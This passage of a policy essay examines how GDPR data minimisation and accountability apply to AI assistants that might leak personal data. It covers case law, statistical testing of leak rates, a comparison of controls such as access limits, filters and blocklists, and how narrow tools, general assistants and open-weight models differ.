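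The Court also said that national courts must examine how a controller applied its measures and what effect they had in practice, not only what it intended. An expert's report is not always necessary or sufficient, and a recent review by an independent authority may remove the need for one. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a commentary on the case, calls it the first judgment specifically about those requirements. The Court's reasoning should also apply to minimisation, since Article 5(2) covers both principles. If it does, the housing association's test results are better evidence than its privacy policy, and the date of the tests matters.

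Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to make such results decisive under the EU's AI Act. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. Statistical tests would then have to show that the system stays below that rate, and the developer would repeat them after any significant change. The resulting certificate would not cover malicious attacks. Levy and Perl compare the acceptable rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate.

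Whether anyone can test for such a limit depends on how strict it is. Levy and Perl mention aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a similar standard for answers would take three billion tests without a failure. A data protection authority could more sensibly set separate limits for different kinds of leak, since a contractor's office number matters less than the name of a person who made a complaint. It could also consider how many people are affected. The AEPD points out that an error rate of 0.01 per cent may be acceptable for some purposes when 1,000 adults use a system, but means 45,000 errors across the EU's population of 450 million.

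The CJEU's refusal to treat an expert's report as automatically sufficient suggests that an official limit of, say, 50 leaks a month would not give the association permission to leak a tenant's data. Even if the association met the limit, she could still argue that a simple, cheap measure would have protected her. The limit would mainly help the authority, which would not have to investigate each leak before acting against an association that exceeded it.

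Averages can hide failures here as well. The EDPS recommends that institutions buying an AI system ask the supplier whether its false positive and false negative rates are similar for different groups. If the filter recognises names 98 per cent of the time for 90 per cent of the people at risk, and 68 per cent of the time for the other 10 per cent, its overall recall is 95 per cent, but the second group has about 16 times as many leaks per person.

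The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* tells organisations to keep a record when they discover a statistical flaw in a system that may have affected an inference about somebody. An association that finds such a gap in its filter should similarly record the gap and what it did about it.

### The controls side by side

*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes rules that can help software enforce a purpose. A system can apply them when someone requests data, and auditors can apply them again later. Experts still have to decide what the purpose is. The table compares the controls on this point and several others.

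| Control | When it acts | Does it need a known purpose? | Can it judge context? | Extra data it collects | Can the operator undo a mistake? | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting and masking training text | Before training | A list of functions is enough for contact details | Hardly | Little or none | Only by training again | Read the selection rules and search a sample |
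| Limiting access to documents | Before the model writes | Yes | By user and task | Logins and roles | Yes, by changing a permission | Log in as a test tenant and try to reach a neighbour's file |
| Instructions and refusal training | While the model writes | Only for specific instructions | Partly, and unreliably | None from users | Instructions easily, training less so | Run its own test prompts |
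| Output filter | Before delivery | Not for fixed types of detail | Only if it knows who is asking | Sometimes the reader's identity | Yes, by releasing the answer | Measure recall and false positives on a labelled sample |
| Blocklist | After a complaint, then before later answers | No | Hardly | The details people want hidden | Yes, by removing the entry | Ask for a blocked detail in several wordings |
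| Monitoring | After delivery | Yes, to recognise what is excessive | Yes, if a person reads the answer | Stored conversations | It can delete logs but not recall an answer | Inspect the findings and the repairs |
| Unlearning or retraining | After a fault, for later answers | No | No | A copy of the text to remove | With difficulty | Compare the old and new models |

Controls that depend on a known purpose tend to be the easiest to check. A regulator can test the access limits in an afternoon because the association has said whose records each tenant may see.

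### A narrow tool, a general assistant and an open-weight model

For a narrow tool like the tenant assistant, access limits should come first, because the operator knows the purpose and the users. A filter can block answers that include other people's details from a tenant's own file, and staff can read the blocked answers and a small random sample of the rest. Test results are most informative for this kind of tool, because tenants ask similar questions from month to month and the association can repeat the tests whenever it changes the system.

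A general assistant has to rely more on limits by type of data, such as refusals and filters for private home addresses, and on a blocklist for people who complain. If users connect their email or files, the operator can still grant access one task at a time.

A single leak rate is much less informative about such a system. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in use answer billions a day. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, 3,000 tests without a leak cannot rule out a million leaks a day, and lowering that limit to 1,000 would take three million such tests. The paper proposes measuring how likely the model is to fail on each test question, then extrapolating from the worst 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of questions to rarer ones. Its forecasts can depend heavily on which questions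 the test contains.

When estimates are this uncertain, it matters whether they are too high or too low. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that, in small models, methods that tend to overestimate rare failures did best when the scoring penalised errors in one direction more heavily. A regulator has good reason to prefer such methods, because underestimating the risk leaves people exposed, while overestimating it gives the operator some extra work.

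The developer of an open-weight model can do little after release, so it relies on selecting and cleaning its training text. It has no typical user whose questions it could sample, so tests in which researchers try to extract personal data are more useful than measuring how often the model leaks such data when asked ordinary questions. The EDPB lists resistance to such attacks among the evidence that authorities can consider when a developer claims its model is anonymous.

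An organisation that runs an open-weight model is much better placed to enforce data minimisation than the model's developer. If the housing association installs one on its own servers, it can apply every control that suits a narrow tool, and its tenants' questions never reach an outside provider. The model still contains whatever it memorised, but a filter can check the output for that data, and tenants cannot switch the filter off.
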